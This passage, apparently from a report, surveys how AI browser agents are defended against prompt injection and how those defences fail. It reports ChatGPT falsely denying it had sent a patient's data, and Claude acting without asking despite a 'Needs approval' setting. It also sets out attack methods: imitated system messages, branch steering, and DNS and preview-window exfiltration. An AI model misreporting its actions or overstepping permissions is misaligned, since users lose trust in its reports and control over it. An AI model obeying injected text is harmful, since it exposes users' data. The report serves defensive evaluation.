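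Spotlighting, the marking of untrusted text, comes from a March 2024 Microsoft Research paper. Microsoft has since added it to Prompt Shields, its product for protecting AI applications from prompt injection, and Microsoft (2025) lists it among the company's own preventive measures. According to Parker, Google uses techniques like spotlighting in Chrome to make Gemini strongly prefer user and system instructions to anything on the page. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a similar technique, in which Google surrounds the content with reminders to Gemini to do the user's task and ignore any hostile instructions.

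A company can assure a buyer that it marks all outside text, but not that the model will heed the marking.

A detector tries to find the attack and keep it away from the model. When a user asks Gemini about their email, Google's classifiers look for malicious instructions in the messages. If they find any, they can filter out the affected message and let Gemini answer from the rest, and the user sees a notice. In Chrome, a classifier checks every page the agent sees while the agent plans its next step, and stops actions based on content it judges to be a deliberate attack. Parker concedes that the classifier "cannot flag everything".

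Prompt injections are hard to detect in email because ordinary mail also contains instructions. A request such as "Please forward this to accounts by Friday" is nearly always harmless, and a detector strict enough to catch every malicious version would also hold up many legitimate emails.

Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes Prompt Shields, which Microsoft sells, as a model that the company fine-tuned to detect and block malicious prompts. Yet Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems to contain it.

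Google has given the fullest account of how it keeps its detectors up to date. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains that the company collects attacks from its human testers, automated testing, outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each new attack, check it for duplicates and catalogue it. A tool called Simula then generates variants. Google uses some of these to retrain its detectors and holds others back for testing. Because retraining takes time, Google can also make a quick "point fix", such as blocking a particular pattern of text.

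To measure the effect of a change, Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with the defence on and then off. It therefore has the before-and-after figures a buyer would want, but Gavish published none of them. The only number in his post, a 75% boost in synthetic data generation, measures how much test material Google produces rather than how safe anyone is.

Parker describes a comparable process for Chrome, in which automated systems build malicious websites in a closed environment and try to derail the agent. Google prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as those in social media posts and advertisements, and attacks that do lasting harm. It measures the attack success rate after every engineering change, but Parker did not publish those results either.

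### Perplexity's published detector

Perplexity released its detector, BrowseSafe, along with the data for testing it. This gives outsiders more to work with than a description of a private classifier, and lets them find faults. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which extends the original data, points out that the injections in it were synthetic. A detector might also score well by picking up differences in topic or writing style, without recognising injections. The new collection has 38,675 attacked pages and comes with two small detectors, one for page text and one for screenshots. Overall, these were more accurate than the leading general-purpose models and much cheaper to run.

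None of this gives a success rate for the browser itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of AI agents, found that Perplexity had published research on prompt injection but had documented neither a safety evaluation method nor results for Comet. A buyer can test the detector, but would still need Perplexity to confirm which version runs in Comet and what happens after it flags a possible attack.

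### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences of all these kinds, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. Its 14 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the companies almost certainly knew the results. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

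The defences' inventors had mostly tested them against fixed lists of known attacks, or against automated attacks not designed for the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, which change the attack in response to the defence. Their attacks repeatedly generate candidates, score how close each comes to success, and use the best to produce the next batch. In some experiments a language model was trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, and in others a search program had a model rewrite the most promising ones. The team also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, as security researchers usually do, because it wanted to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how much computing power that takes.

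The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The table gives the automated results for most of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
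| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks prepared in advance | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks prepared in advance | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time on a dummy request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows the method |

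Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in the same test environment. The adaptive attacks got past defences of this sort by presenting the malicious step as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Marking the text does little to prevent this, because the model processes the step as part of that task. Against the trained models, the attacker most often imitated messages from the system itself. The detectors missed injections that read like routine office instructions, such as a notice that company policy requires staff to delete a certain file whenever they reschedule a meeting. According to Nasr and colleagues, detectors could not flag such text without also raising many more false alarms.

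These figures do not mean that nine out of ten malicious emails would hijack a commercial browser agent. The team worked on test benches and mostly attacked one defence at a time, although its attacks also got past several detectors combined. Its search program could see the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger sending email cannot. The attacker could also try repeatedly before its success counted. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they are easy to add and they stop unsophisticated attackers.

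Nasr and colleagues argue, from experience with image-recognition systems, that training on a fixed set of attacks fails against an attacker who adapts. Adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it keeps optimising the attacks while the model learns, and even then only against the kinds of attack it covers. By this standard, OpenAI's loop is a better design than a single round of training on old attacks, but a company can't do the training once and consider it finished.

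### What the results of 2026 add

OpenAI supplied many of the missing measurements in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attacker that OpenAI trained alongside a group of defending models. Two of its authors, Milad Nasr and Kai Xiao, had also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

In each round, the attacker may alter one item that the defender will read, such as an email body or part of a web page. The attacker earns a reward if the injection works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and for completing the user's task. Rewarding task completion discourages the defender from staying safe by doing nothing. The attacker tended to settle into a single style of attack when OpenAI used one defender, but learned to look for each model's weaknesses when there were several.

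OpenAI reported in the accompanying post, *GPT-Red* (2026), that GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public competition, against 13% for human red-teamers. This result conflicts with Anthropic's view of human testers. But it covers scenarios that someone had already specified, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

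One episode shows the loop working as OpenAI described it in December. An early version of GPT-Red found that writing in the style of the target's own reasoning could make the target treat the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion. In tests where such text came through the user's side of the conversation, the attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI trained later models against it, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers discovered the same attack at about the same time, so OpenAI's head start over outsiders may sometimes be short.

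OpenAI used attacks from the finished GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. In the post's most flattering result, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but these arrive in the conversation itself and not in a web page or email. On indirect injections in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded, without the product's other safeguards. Wallace and colleagues also kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some whole types of task out of the training, then tested GPT-5.6 on them. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time, depending on the test. Grading errors account for some of the failures, but the training still carried over only partly to attacks stronger than those the model had trained on, much as Nasr and colleagues would have predicted.

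OpenAI says it checked for excessive refusals and found the model's ordinary capabilities unaffected, which answers one of the questions left open in December. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The paper dates the use of GPT-Red's predecessors in training from GPT-5.2, but the post dates it from GPT-5.3.

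Other teams have continued to break defences. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that could only send text to the defended model and read its output. Leading defences remained vulnerable to it across 13 benchmarks.

Kurakin and colleagues went further in testing how the attacker's strength affects the result. They had groups of AI agents share notes while attacking seven models in 100 scenarios, with the defences outside the Gemini models switched off. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when the attacking agents ran on any of three Gemini Flash models. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after the full 320. After 320 tries, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10% of scenarios, and three leading models with publicly downloadable weights resisted in 1% each.

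Google could truthfully have reported a perfect score for Gemini 4 Argon by choosing a weaker attacker. The same applies to any company's results, and a good score also goes out of date as attackers get access to stronger models. The experiment was harsh on the model in one respect, because the injected instructions asked only for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. A model might agree to log a blood pressure reading but refuse a bank transfer. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps to cause real harm. In a smaller trial on different scenarios, with Google's outside defences running, their attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 cases, with at most 25 tries per case.

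### What a buyer can ask for

A working classifier and a missing one look the same to a customer until an attack arrives, so a buyer has to ask for evidence. Five requests would go a long way:

- Results for the exact product and model version on sale, with a list of the safeguards that were running. OpenAI's figures for indirect injections describe a model without its surrounding safeguards, and Anthropic's automatic screening belongs to a particular approval mode.
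- A test by an adaptive attacker, including which model powered it, how many tries it had and what it knew about the defence. A score on a fixed list of old attacks is not enough.
- The success rate with each defence on and off. Google already runs this comparison for Workspace.
- The share of ordinary tasks that the safeguards wrongly block or interrupt.
- Proof of upkeep, meaning the dates of the latest retraining and classifier updates, the usual time from finding an attack to releasing a fix, and a rerun of old attacks after every model change.

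Some of this may already be in a company's documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, for example, has a section on prompt injection, and a buyer can reasonably expect one with each new version. Companies have a good reason not to publish working attacks, which would help criminals. That reason doesn't apply to success rates, and an independent tester could examine the attacks under a confidentiality agreement.

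Even with good answers, the buyer still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a minimal rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. That is stricter than most customers will want to be, but an attacker can target many agents with little effort. If an injection worked on one agent in a thousand, someone who sent it to 50,000 agents could expect to hijack about 50.

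A large customer can also ask to run its own small test. Its engineers could hide a line in a document telling the agent to end its summary with a particular word, then check whether the agent follows the instruction. Passing would prove little, but an agent that fails such a simple test should not have access to anyone's email.

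## Limits on what a hijacked agent can reach

Training and classifiers still let some attacks through. A company can plan for those by assuming that some injected instructions will succeed and restricting what the hijacked model can do. David C of the NCSC recommends this approach, and Google and OpenAI have each built a version of it. In Chrome, Google checks every step the agent proposes and limits the sites it can use. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode switches off the ChatGPT features that could leak a user's data.

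### Buying a T-shirt in Chrome

Parker illustrates Chrome's design with an agent that shops for T-shirts. A user might ask it to find a plain blue one and put it in the cart. The planner, which is the Gemini model that chooses the next action, reads the shop's page and proposes clicking "Add to cart". Before Chrome clicks anything, a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the proposal with the user's request. The Critic receives only metadata describing the proposed action, not the page's raw content, and either approves or vetoes the action. After a veto, it sends feedback to the planner, which revises its plan. After repeated vetoes, the planner can hand control back to the user.

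Suppose an attacker has posted a review of the T-shirt that contains an instruction to open the user's webmail and look for receipts. The planner reads the review with the rest of the page, and the instruction may deceive it. The Critic then receives the user's request for a T-shirt and the planner's proposal to open a mailbox, which don't match. It doesn't see the attacker's excuse for the detour (an "order verification step", say), because it doesn't see the page.

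Agent Origin Sets are a second obstacle to the same attack. For each task, a gating function picks the relevant sites from those the planner proposes and sorts them into two sets. The agent may only read sites in the first set, but may also click and type on sites in the second. The shop would be in the second set, and a site with a sizing chart might be in the first. The user's webmail would be in neither, so Chrome would not open it unless a variant of the Critic first judged it relevant to the task.

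The sets also determine what the planner can read. Many web pages contain frames from other sites, often advertisements. If a frame comes from a site outside the sets, Chrome does not send it to the model, so an instruction hidden in a banner advertisement never reaches the planner. This doesn't block the review, because the shop serves it from its own address.

An attacker might also try to get data out without opening the mailbox. The owner of a web server can see every URL that visitors request from it, so an agent can reveal where the user lives just by opening a URL that contains their home town. Chrome therefore uses ordinary software to restrict any URL the model writes to known, public ones.

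| Step | What carries it out | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next action | Planner, which reads web pages | Model |
| Approving or vetoing the action | User Alignment Critic | Model |
| Keeping raw web content away from the Critic | Chrome's architecture | Deterministic |
| Judging whether a new site is relevant | A variant of the Critic | Model |
| Withholding content from sites outside the sets | Browser | Deterministic |
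| Restricting addresses that the model writes | Software check | Deterministic |

Enforcement in this design is mostly deterministic, but a model makes most of the decisions being enforced. If webmail is outside the sets, nothing the planner writes can make Chrome show it the inbox. However, if a user asks the agent to return their last order, the agent may well need to find the receipt in their email, and the gating function would then be right to add webmail to the sets.

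### What the Critic and the sets can miss

Parker claims only that nobody can poison the Critic "directly from the web", which leaves open an indirect route through the planner. If a deceived planner proposes typing the attacker's words into a text box, and the metadata includes those words, they reach the Critic. Parker does not list what the metadata contains, so outsiders can't tell how much of an attacker's text could get through this way.

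The Critic also has difficulty catching an attack that resembles the task. A review might lead the planner to choose a much more expensive blue T-shirt from the attacker's own label. The proposed action is still to put a blue T-shirt in the cart, so the Critic, which has not read the page, has little basis for rejecting it. The harm is limited because the user should get a chance to check the order before paying.

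Origin sets work at the level of whole sites, so they can miss harmful actions within one site. A shop that lets the agent fill a cart may also let it publish a review, and an attacker could inject an instruction to post a review that includes the user's delivery address. Reading the address and posting the review both happen at an approved site, so only the Critic could block the attack. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a research system, COBRA, that uses an approved map of each site's operations to distinguish between actions within a site, such as different kinds of request to the same web address. Somebody has to produce these maps, although automated crawling can approximate them. COBRA also does not yet protect against harmful text inside an otherwise valid request, such as the delivery address in an ordinary-looking review.

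Chrome's users may not have the whole design. Hiding unrelated frames from the planner depends on the read-only set, which Google's first version did not track, so in December 2025 this protection was planned but perhaps not shipped. Berschadski wrote in August 2026 that Chrome prevents a compromised agent from acting arbitrarily on unrelated, logged-in sites. The simpler first version would already do that, and his description includes no limits on reading.

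Berschadski adds one control that companies can buy, Chrome Enterprise Premium, which applies a company's data-loss rules to both the employee and the agent. It can, for instance, block transfers of financial data to public AI services. It also denies the agent any data the employee has no right to open or export. This second restriction is sensible but does little against prompt injection, because the attacker wants to misuse rights the employee does have.

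### Cross-site leaks in Comet and Atlas

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily data crosses from one site to another through an agent. The tests covered Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and three open-source agents, but not Chrome.

In each trial, the agent first did an ordinary task on a page with private information, such as a bank account or an insurance policy. It then did another on a page from a different site, where the researchers had planted an instruction to write down what it had read earlier. The browser's same-origin policy did not help, because the agent keeps the session's history as context for later steps, and that history contained the private data. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the instruction asked for.

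Wang and colleagues tested the commercial browsers by hand, with three runs for each of 50 pairs of sites. In total, Atlas leaked in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked in between 60% and 70% of runs with each of the three models they tried in it. Leaks were most common when the destination was an imitation Google Form, with 29 in 30 runs of Atlas, perhaps because requests for personal details are normal in a form. Most of the pages were imitations, and the researchers wrote the attacks by hand. On the open-source agents, attacks refined by an automated search generally worked better than handwritten ones.

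When the researchers removed the planted instructions from these trials, the leaks stopped. But they also produced a leak without an attacker. They put one site's page in a frame inside another's and asked BrowserOS, one of the open-source agents, to summarise everything visible and paste the summary into the outer page. BrowserOS copied private data out of the frame every time. Chrome's full design would address this case by not showing the model a frame from an unrelated site.

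The researchers' remedy, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. The labels carry over to any text the agent produces from that material. If the agent is about to write labelled data into a different site, the browser stops and asks the user. With SOPGuard installed, the leak rate in BrowserOS fell to zero, partly because transfers the user approves no longer count as leaks. Running time rose by 2% to 6%, with no significant loss in completed tasks. SOPGuard is stricter than Chrome's sets, which allow data from any readable site to reach any writable one. It would also interrupt the user more, because some tasks consist of moving data between sites, such as collecting ingredients from a recipe and ordering them elsewhere.

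Perplexity's published detector does not restrict the agent once an attack has succeeded. Anthropic's nearest counterpart to the Critic, a check that reviews each of Claude's actions against the user's request, is also probabilistic. Microsoft advises developers to contain injections they cannot prevent, and its researchers have built FIDES, a system that labels data by source and keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. FIDES is a research system, so it is not evidence of what protects Copilot users.

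### CaMeL and the price of a stronger guarantee

Parker says the Critic was partly inspired by CaMeL, which a team at Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025. CaMeL is much stricter than Chrome, because the model that makes the plan never reads anything an attacker could have written.

Willison proposed an earlier form of this in 2023. His design divided an assistant into a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads emails and documents but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by name, so it can tell the software to display "email summary 1" without receiving the summary itself.

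*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that the DeepMind team found in Willison's own design. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's email address and the document's name. The privileged model makes a good plan, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, and an instruction planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong person.

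CaMeL closes this gap by keeping track of data:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before any model has read the notes.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. When a step involves reading untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable.
3. The interpreter attaches tags to each value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, these "capabilities" record where the value came from and who may read it. An address extracted from the notes is tagged as coming from the notes.
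4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies a policy to the values involved. The policy might allow email only to recipients the user trusts, and ask the user about anyone else.

No model takes part in the last step, so nothing written in the notes can override the policy. Willison, who had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection until then, called CaMeL the first defence he knew of that claimed strong guarantees.

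The DeepMind team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, banking and similar tools while reading text with planted instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks while performing comparably on the tasks.

Later tests have confirmed CaMeL's security but found a greater loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test and had an interest in the outcome, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. This suggests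 that much of the loss comes from the policies rather than from the division into two models. An automated test may exaggerate the policies' effect if there is no user to approve the actions they block.

A real user would have to give those approvals, and the DeepMind team acknowledged the burden. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and people who are constantly asked for permission tend to stop reading the requests.

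Chrome takes the idea of an isolated model from CaMeL but uses it at a different point. CaMeL isolates the planner, so an attacker cannot add a step to the plan. Chrome's planner reads each page before choosing the next step, so an attacker can get it to propose a harmful step, which the isolated Critic must then recognise. Parker also describes nothing like CaMeL's tags. If the agent wrote an email address into a form, the Critic could judge whether writing an address fits the task, but it would have no record of whether the address came from the user or a stranger's comment.

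Google had a practical reason not to go as far as CaMeL. A browser agent has to look at the page to know where to click, and a planner that never sees the page must prepare for everything it might contain. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work through a screen. The planner writes the whole plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it can predict, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan went unused in a given run. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. It did substantially better when allowed several independent attempts, but few people would want an agent to repeat an action such as a bank transfer.

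Foerster and colleagues also had to leave out the policies. An interpreter can apply a rule to "send email" because the command includes the action and the recipient. A rule is of little use for "click at this point on the screen", because the click might log the user in or delete a file.

An attacker who cannot change an agent's plan can still influence which part of it the agent follows. In one of the team's experiments, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) states that untrusted data can determine which of the planner's branches the agent takes, but cannot add a new one.

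Garby and colleagues found a different kind of gap in what CaMeL tracks. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on secret data changes it. If the secret causes the program to skip that step, the variable stays unmarked, even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. They also found that a part of the software that retries failed programs, which CaMeL does not track, could leak a secret one bit at a time. In both cases, CaMeL applied a strict rule correctly, but the data left by a path the rule did not cover. Something similar happened to OpenAI's strictest setting within months of its release.

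### What Lockdown Mode switches off

Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released to large organisations on 13 February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts and smaller businesses on 4 June, is meant to block the last stage of an attack, when data leaves. OpenAI described it in February as deterministically disabling tools that an attacker could use for exfiltration. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, these changes follow when someone turns it on:

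- ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI has already stored.
- It may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web.
- Deep research, which compiles reports from many web sources, and agent mode are unavailable.
- Users cannot let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, connect to the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though it can work on files that the user uploads.

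Cached browsing, like Chrome's restriction on the addresses its model writes, is meant to stop an injected instruction from leaking a user's data through a web address. When ChatGPT opens a live page, it sends a request to the server that hosts the page. An injected instruction could have the model put a line from the user's conversation into an address on the attacker's server, and the attacker could then read it in the server's log. With cached browsing, ChatGPT fetches the page from OpenAI's own store. The model may still be deceived into requesting the attacker's address, but the request does not leave OpenAI's network. Displaying an image from the web carries the same risk, because the image also has to be requested from an address.

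This protection doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack, which makes it much stronger than a classifier on the channels it covers. But users lose a lot of functionality. Lockdown Mode turns off ChatGPT's agent mode altogether, so it can't be used to make agent mode safer, and search results may be out of date or missing. The setting also doesn't change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

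Lockdown Mode restricts connected apps differently on personal and employer-managed accounts. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reported that on personal accounts the mode blocks live connections to other services and any action that writes to them, but allows searches of data already copied to OpenAI. On employer-managed accounts, it doesn't automatically disable every app. The administrator chooses which apps and actions remain available, so the protection may vary considerably between companies that use the same setting.

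OpenAI's advice to those administrators shows how many ways data can leak. The company warns them against letting ChatGPT write even to a trusted app unless they can confirm that an attacker cannot see the result. If an outside contractor can read a company's shared channel, for instance, an injected instruction could have ChatGPT post a secret there without contacting any suspicious server.

A user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, for example to load a current web page. The protection then depends on the user remembering which chat contains the sensitive material.

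### Two ways out that OpenAI had missed

Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found two gaps in the boundary around ChatGPT's data. The first was in the environment where ChatGPT runs code to analyse files. OpenAI had designed it to prevent programs from connecting to the internet, and the researchers' attempts to connect directly failed. But programs could still look up internet addresses through the domain name system. These lookups pass through servers outside OpenAI's control and can carry information out to them.

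Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrated the consequence with a custom version of ChatGPT posing as a personal doctor. After a user uploaded lab results and described symptoms, ChatGPT sent the patient's name and its medical assessment to the researchers' server without showing the user a warning or asking for approval. When asked, ChatGPT said it had not sent the data anywhere. Check Point's explanation is that the model operated as if its environment could not send data out, so it didn't treat what it was doing as a transfer.

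The victim had to paste in a malicious prompt or use a malicious custom version of ChatGPT, unlike in the usual indirect injection, which arrives through an email or web page. The missing boundary would matter in either case, because an isolated environment is supposed to stay isolated however the instruction arrives. OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, a week after announcing Lockdown Mode. Check Point published its account on 30 March.

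The second gap was in Lockdown Mode itself. ChatGPT can write a web page and preview it inside the conversation. Since the page may contain hostile code, OpenAI displays it in a sandbox, a restricted area from which code cannot read the rest of the application or contact outside servers without the user's consent. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that the sandbox still permitted new windows, and that neither its restrictions nor Lockdown Mode applied to a window opened in a certain way. An attacker could use that window to send out the user's messages or to display a fake ChatGPT update that led to malware.

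The victim again had to start with something the attacker had made, such as a custom version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. The worst case was in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop application. According to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*, that application opened the window without any click from the user, so chatting with the malicious version was enough to leak the messages. On 18 September OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions responsible. Check Point repeated its attack and confirmed that it no longer worked. The press reported the findings in early November.

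When OpenAI fixed the flaw, people with personal accounts had been able to use Lockdown Mode for three and a half months, and some business customers for seven. The published reports do not establish how long the flaw existed or whether anyone besides the researchers exploited it.

### A control covers the channels on its list

In both cases, the attacker got data out through a channel that OpenAI's rules did not cover, without defeating any of the rules. Programs in the code environment could not open a direct connection, and ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode could not browse the live web, but the data left through an address lookup and a preview window. A deterministic control is reliable for the channels its designers listed, but they may not know every feature of the product.

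OpenAI had explained the safety of cached browsing by saying that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". That could be true and still not make the preview safe, because the application draws the preview on the user's own computer, which has its own internet connection. Engineers looking for every way out of OpenAI's servers could easily have overlooked it.

New features lengthen the list. A week before the news about Lockdown Mode, another company, Parameter Labs, had disclosed a separate flaw in the same preview component, through which a shared chat could take over the account of someone who opened it. Check Point Research had also reported in September that data could pass between users' accounts through ChatGPT's sandbox. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* relays Check Point's advice to "look beyond model security"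 to the applications, connectors and other software around the model. Besides OpenAI's list of what Lockdown Mode disables, a customer would therefore need to know which features can still contact the outside world while it is on, and who has tested them.

Deterministic controls are still worthwhile, partly because fixes to them are easier to verify. Check Point could run the same attack before and after 18 September and see clearly whether it still worked. After a company retrains a model, the same test shows only that one wording now fails, and a slightly different one might succeed. The two kinds of defense also fail differently. A classifier that misses 1% of attacks misses them from the day of its release, whereas Lockdown Mode could stop every attempt on the channels it covered until an attacker learned about the preview window, and then stop none of that attacker's attempts.

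OpenAI says on its help page that the setting "does not guarantee" an end to exfiltration, and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. The flaw in the previews is a good example of an unforeseen combination of features.

Injected instructions can do harm without sending any data out. Lockdown Mode does not keep them out of cached pages or uploaded files, and OpenAI warns that they can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. The setting also does not change how ChatGPT's memory works, so a false statement saved from a poisoned file might reappear in a later conversation. Suppose a purchasing manager uploads bids from three suppliers and asks which is the best value, and one bid contains hidden text telling the model to recommend it. Lockdown Mode would keep the other two bids confidential, but the manager might still sign with the wrong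 supplier.

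## What is left to the user

Lockdown Mode is off until a user or an administrator turns it on. Many other safeguards depend on the user, who has to approve the right websites, keep the agent out of accounts it doesn't need, and read a request before clicking "Allow". The companies choose the defaults, though, and some have changed a good deal since 2025.

### Who approves each step

When Anthropic first piloted its Chrome extension, it expected users to stay closely involved. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) notes that users granted access site by site and that Claude asked them before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Anthropic did not recommend letting Claude act alone.

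Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now describes three modes. In "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action. In "Automatically approve", Claude relies on an automatic check of each action and asks only when needed. In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't ask and nothing checks its actions.

The automatic mode is the default in the newer version of the extension's side panel, which runs as a session of Cowork, another Anthropic agent. Users can switch to another mode, and the panel keeps their choice. In November 2026, the panel was available to Max, Ultra and Team subscribers, and to Enterprise customers whose administrators had enabled it. Anthropic said, as it had in August, that Pro subscribers would get it "in the coming weeks".

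Anthropic has made the same change elsewhere. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the coding agent would start new sessions in automatic mode on Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. In October, Anthropic extended the default to most Claude apps on those plans and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

According to the permissions guide as it stood in late August, Claude needs explicit permission in every mode to enter potentially sensitive information, and it may not make purchases or create accounts in any mode. The guide doesn't explain what enforces these rules in "Skip all approvals". Its list of forbidden actions also includes "Completing instructions from emails or web content", but a successful prompt injection has already made Claude break that rule.

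OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that ChatGPT asks by default before using a new website, unless the user has already allowed the site or chosen a more permissive setting. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports the same default, "Always ask", in the cloud browser. Chrome leaves less of this decision to the user because its gating function determines which sites suit the task.

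A permission setting may not work as its name suggests. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. They set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool.

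ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, by contrast, asked about every action covered by a permission, and the researchers could not approve any of them in advance. In agent mode, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, they found no permission settings for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI's help page did list confirmations for high-impact actions, so the agent may have asked in cases the researchers didn't trigger. Michael and Roesner concluded that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely see or control.

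### Keeping the agent out of the user's accounts

A hijacked agent can do much less damage if it isn't logged in to anything, so Atlas had a logged-out mode, which the user had to choose. In this mode, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent ignored the browser's existing cookies and didn't access any account without the user's specific approval. In a statement that Willison reproduced, OpenAI security chief Stuckey recommended logged-out mode for any task that didn't require the user's accounts, and said logged-in mode was most appropriate for well-defined actions on very trusted sites.

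Logged-out mode ended with Atlas in August 2026. ChatGPT's cloud browser is similar by default because it starts without the user's log-ins. In July, OpenAI told users to use it only on public websites that required no sign-in or payment. By August, users on some plans could sign in. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, users cannot sign the agent out from the website and must clear the site's data in ChatGPT's settings. If they forget, the agent can still access that account during its next task.

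The cloud browser's sign-in form keeps passwords from the model, and Anthropic has a similar arrangement with the password manager 1Password. These precautions are worthwhile, but a hijacked agent can still act without a password in any account that is already signed in.

Some of OpenAI's product decisions also make separation less likely. Its desktop app may suggest Chrome when the extension there can use an existing log-in. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reported that OpenAI found it much harder to get people to change browsers than to add features to the one they already used. That is a sensible commercial reason to work in people's existing browsers, but those are usually where they are logged in to their accounts.

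Anthropic recommends using Claude in Chrome in a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. The user has to set this up, and the agent then can't help with anything in those accounts.

### Confirmations, blocked sites and narrow instructions

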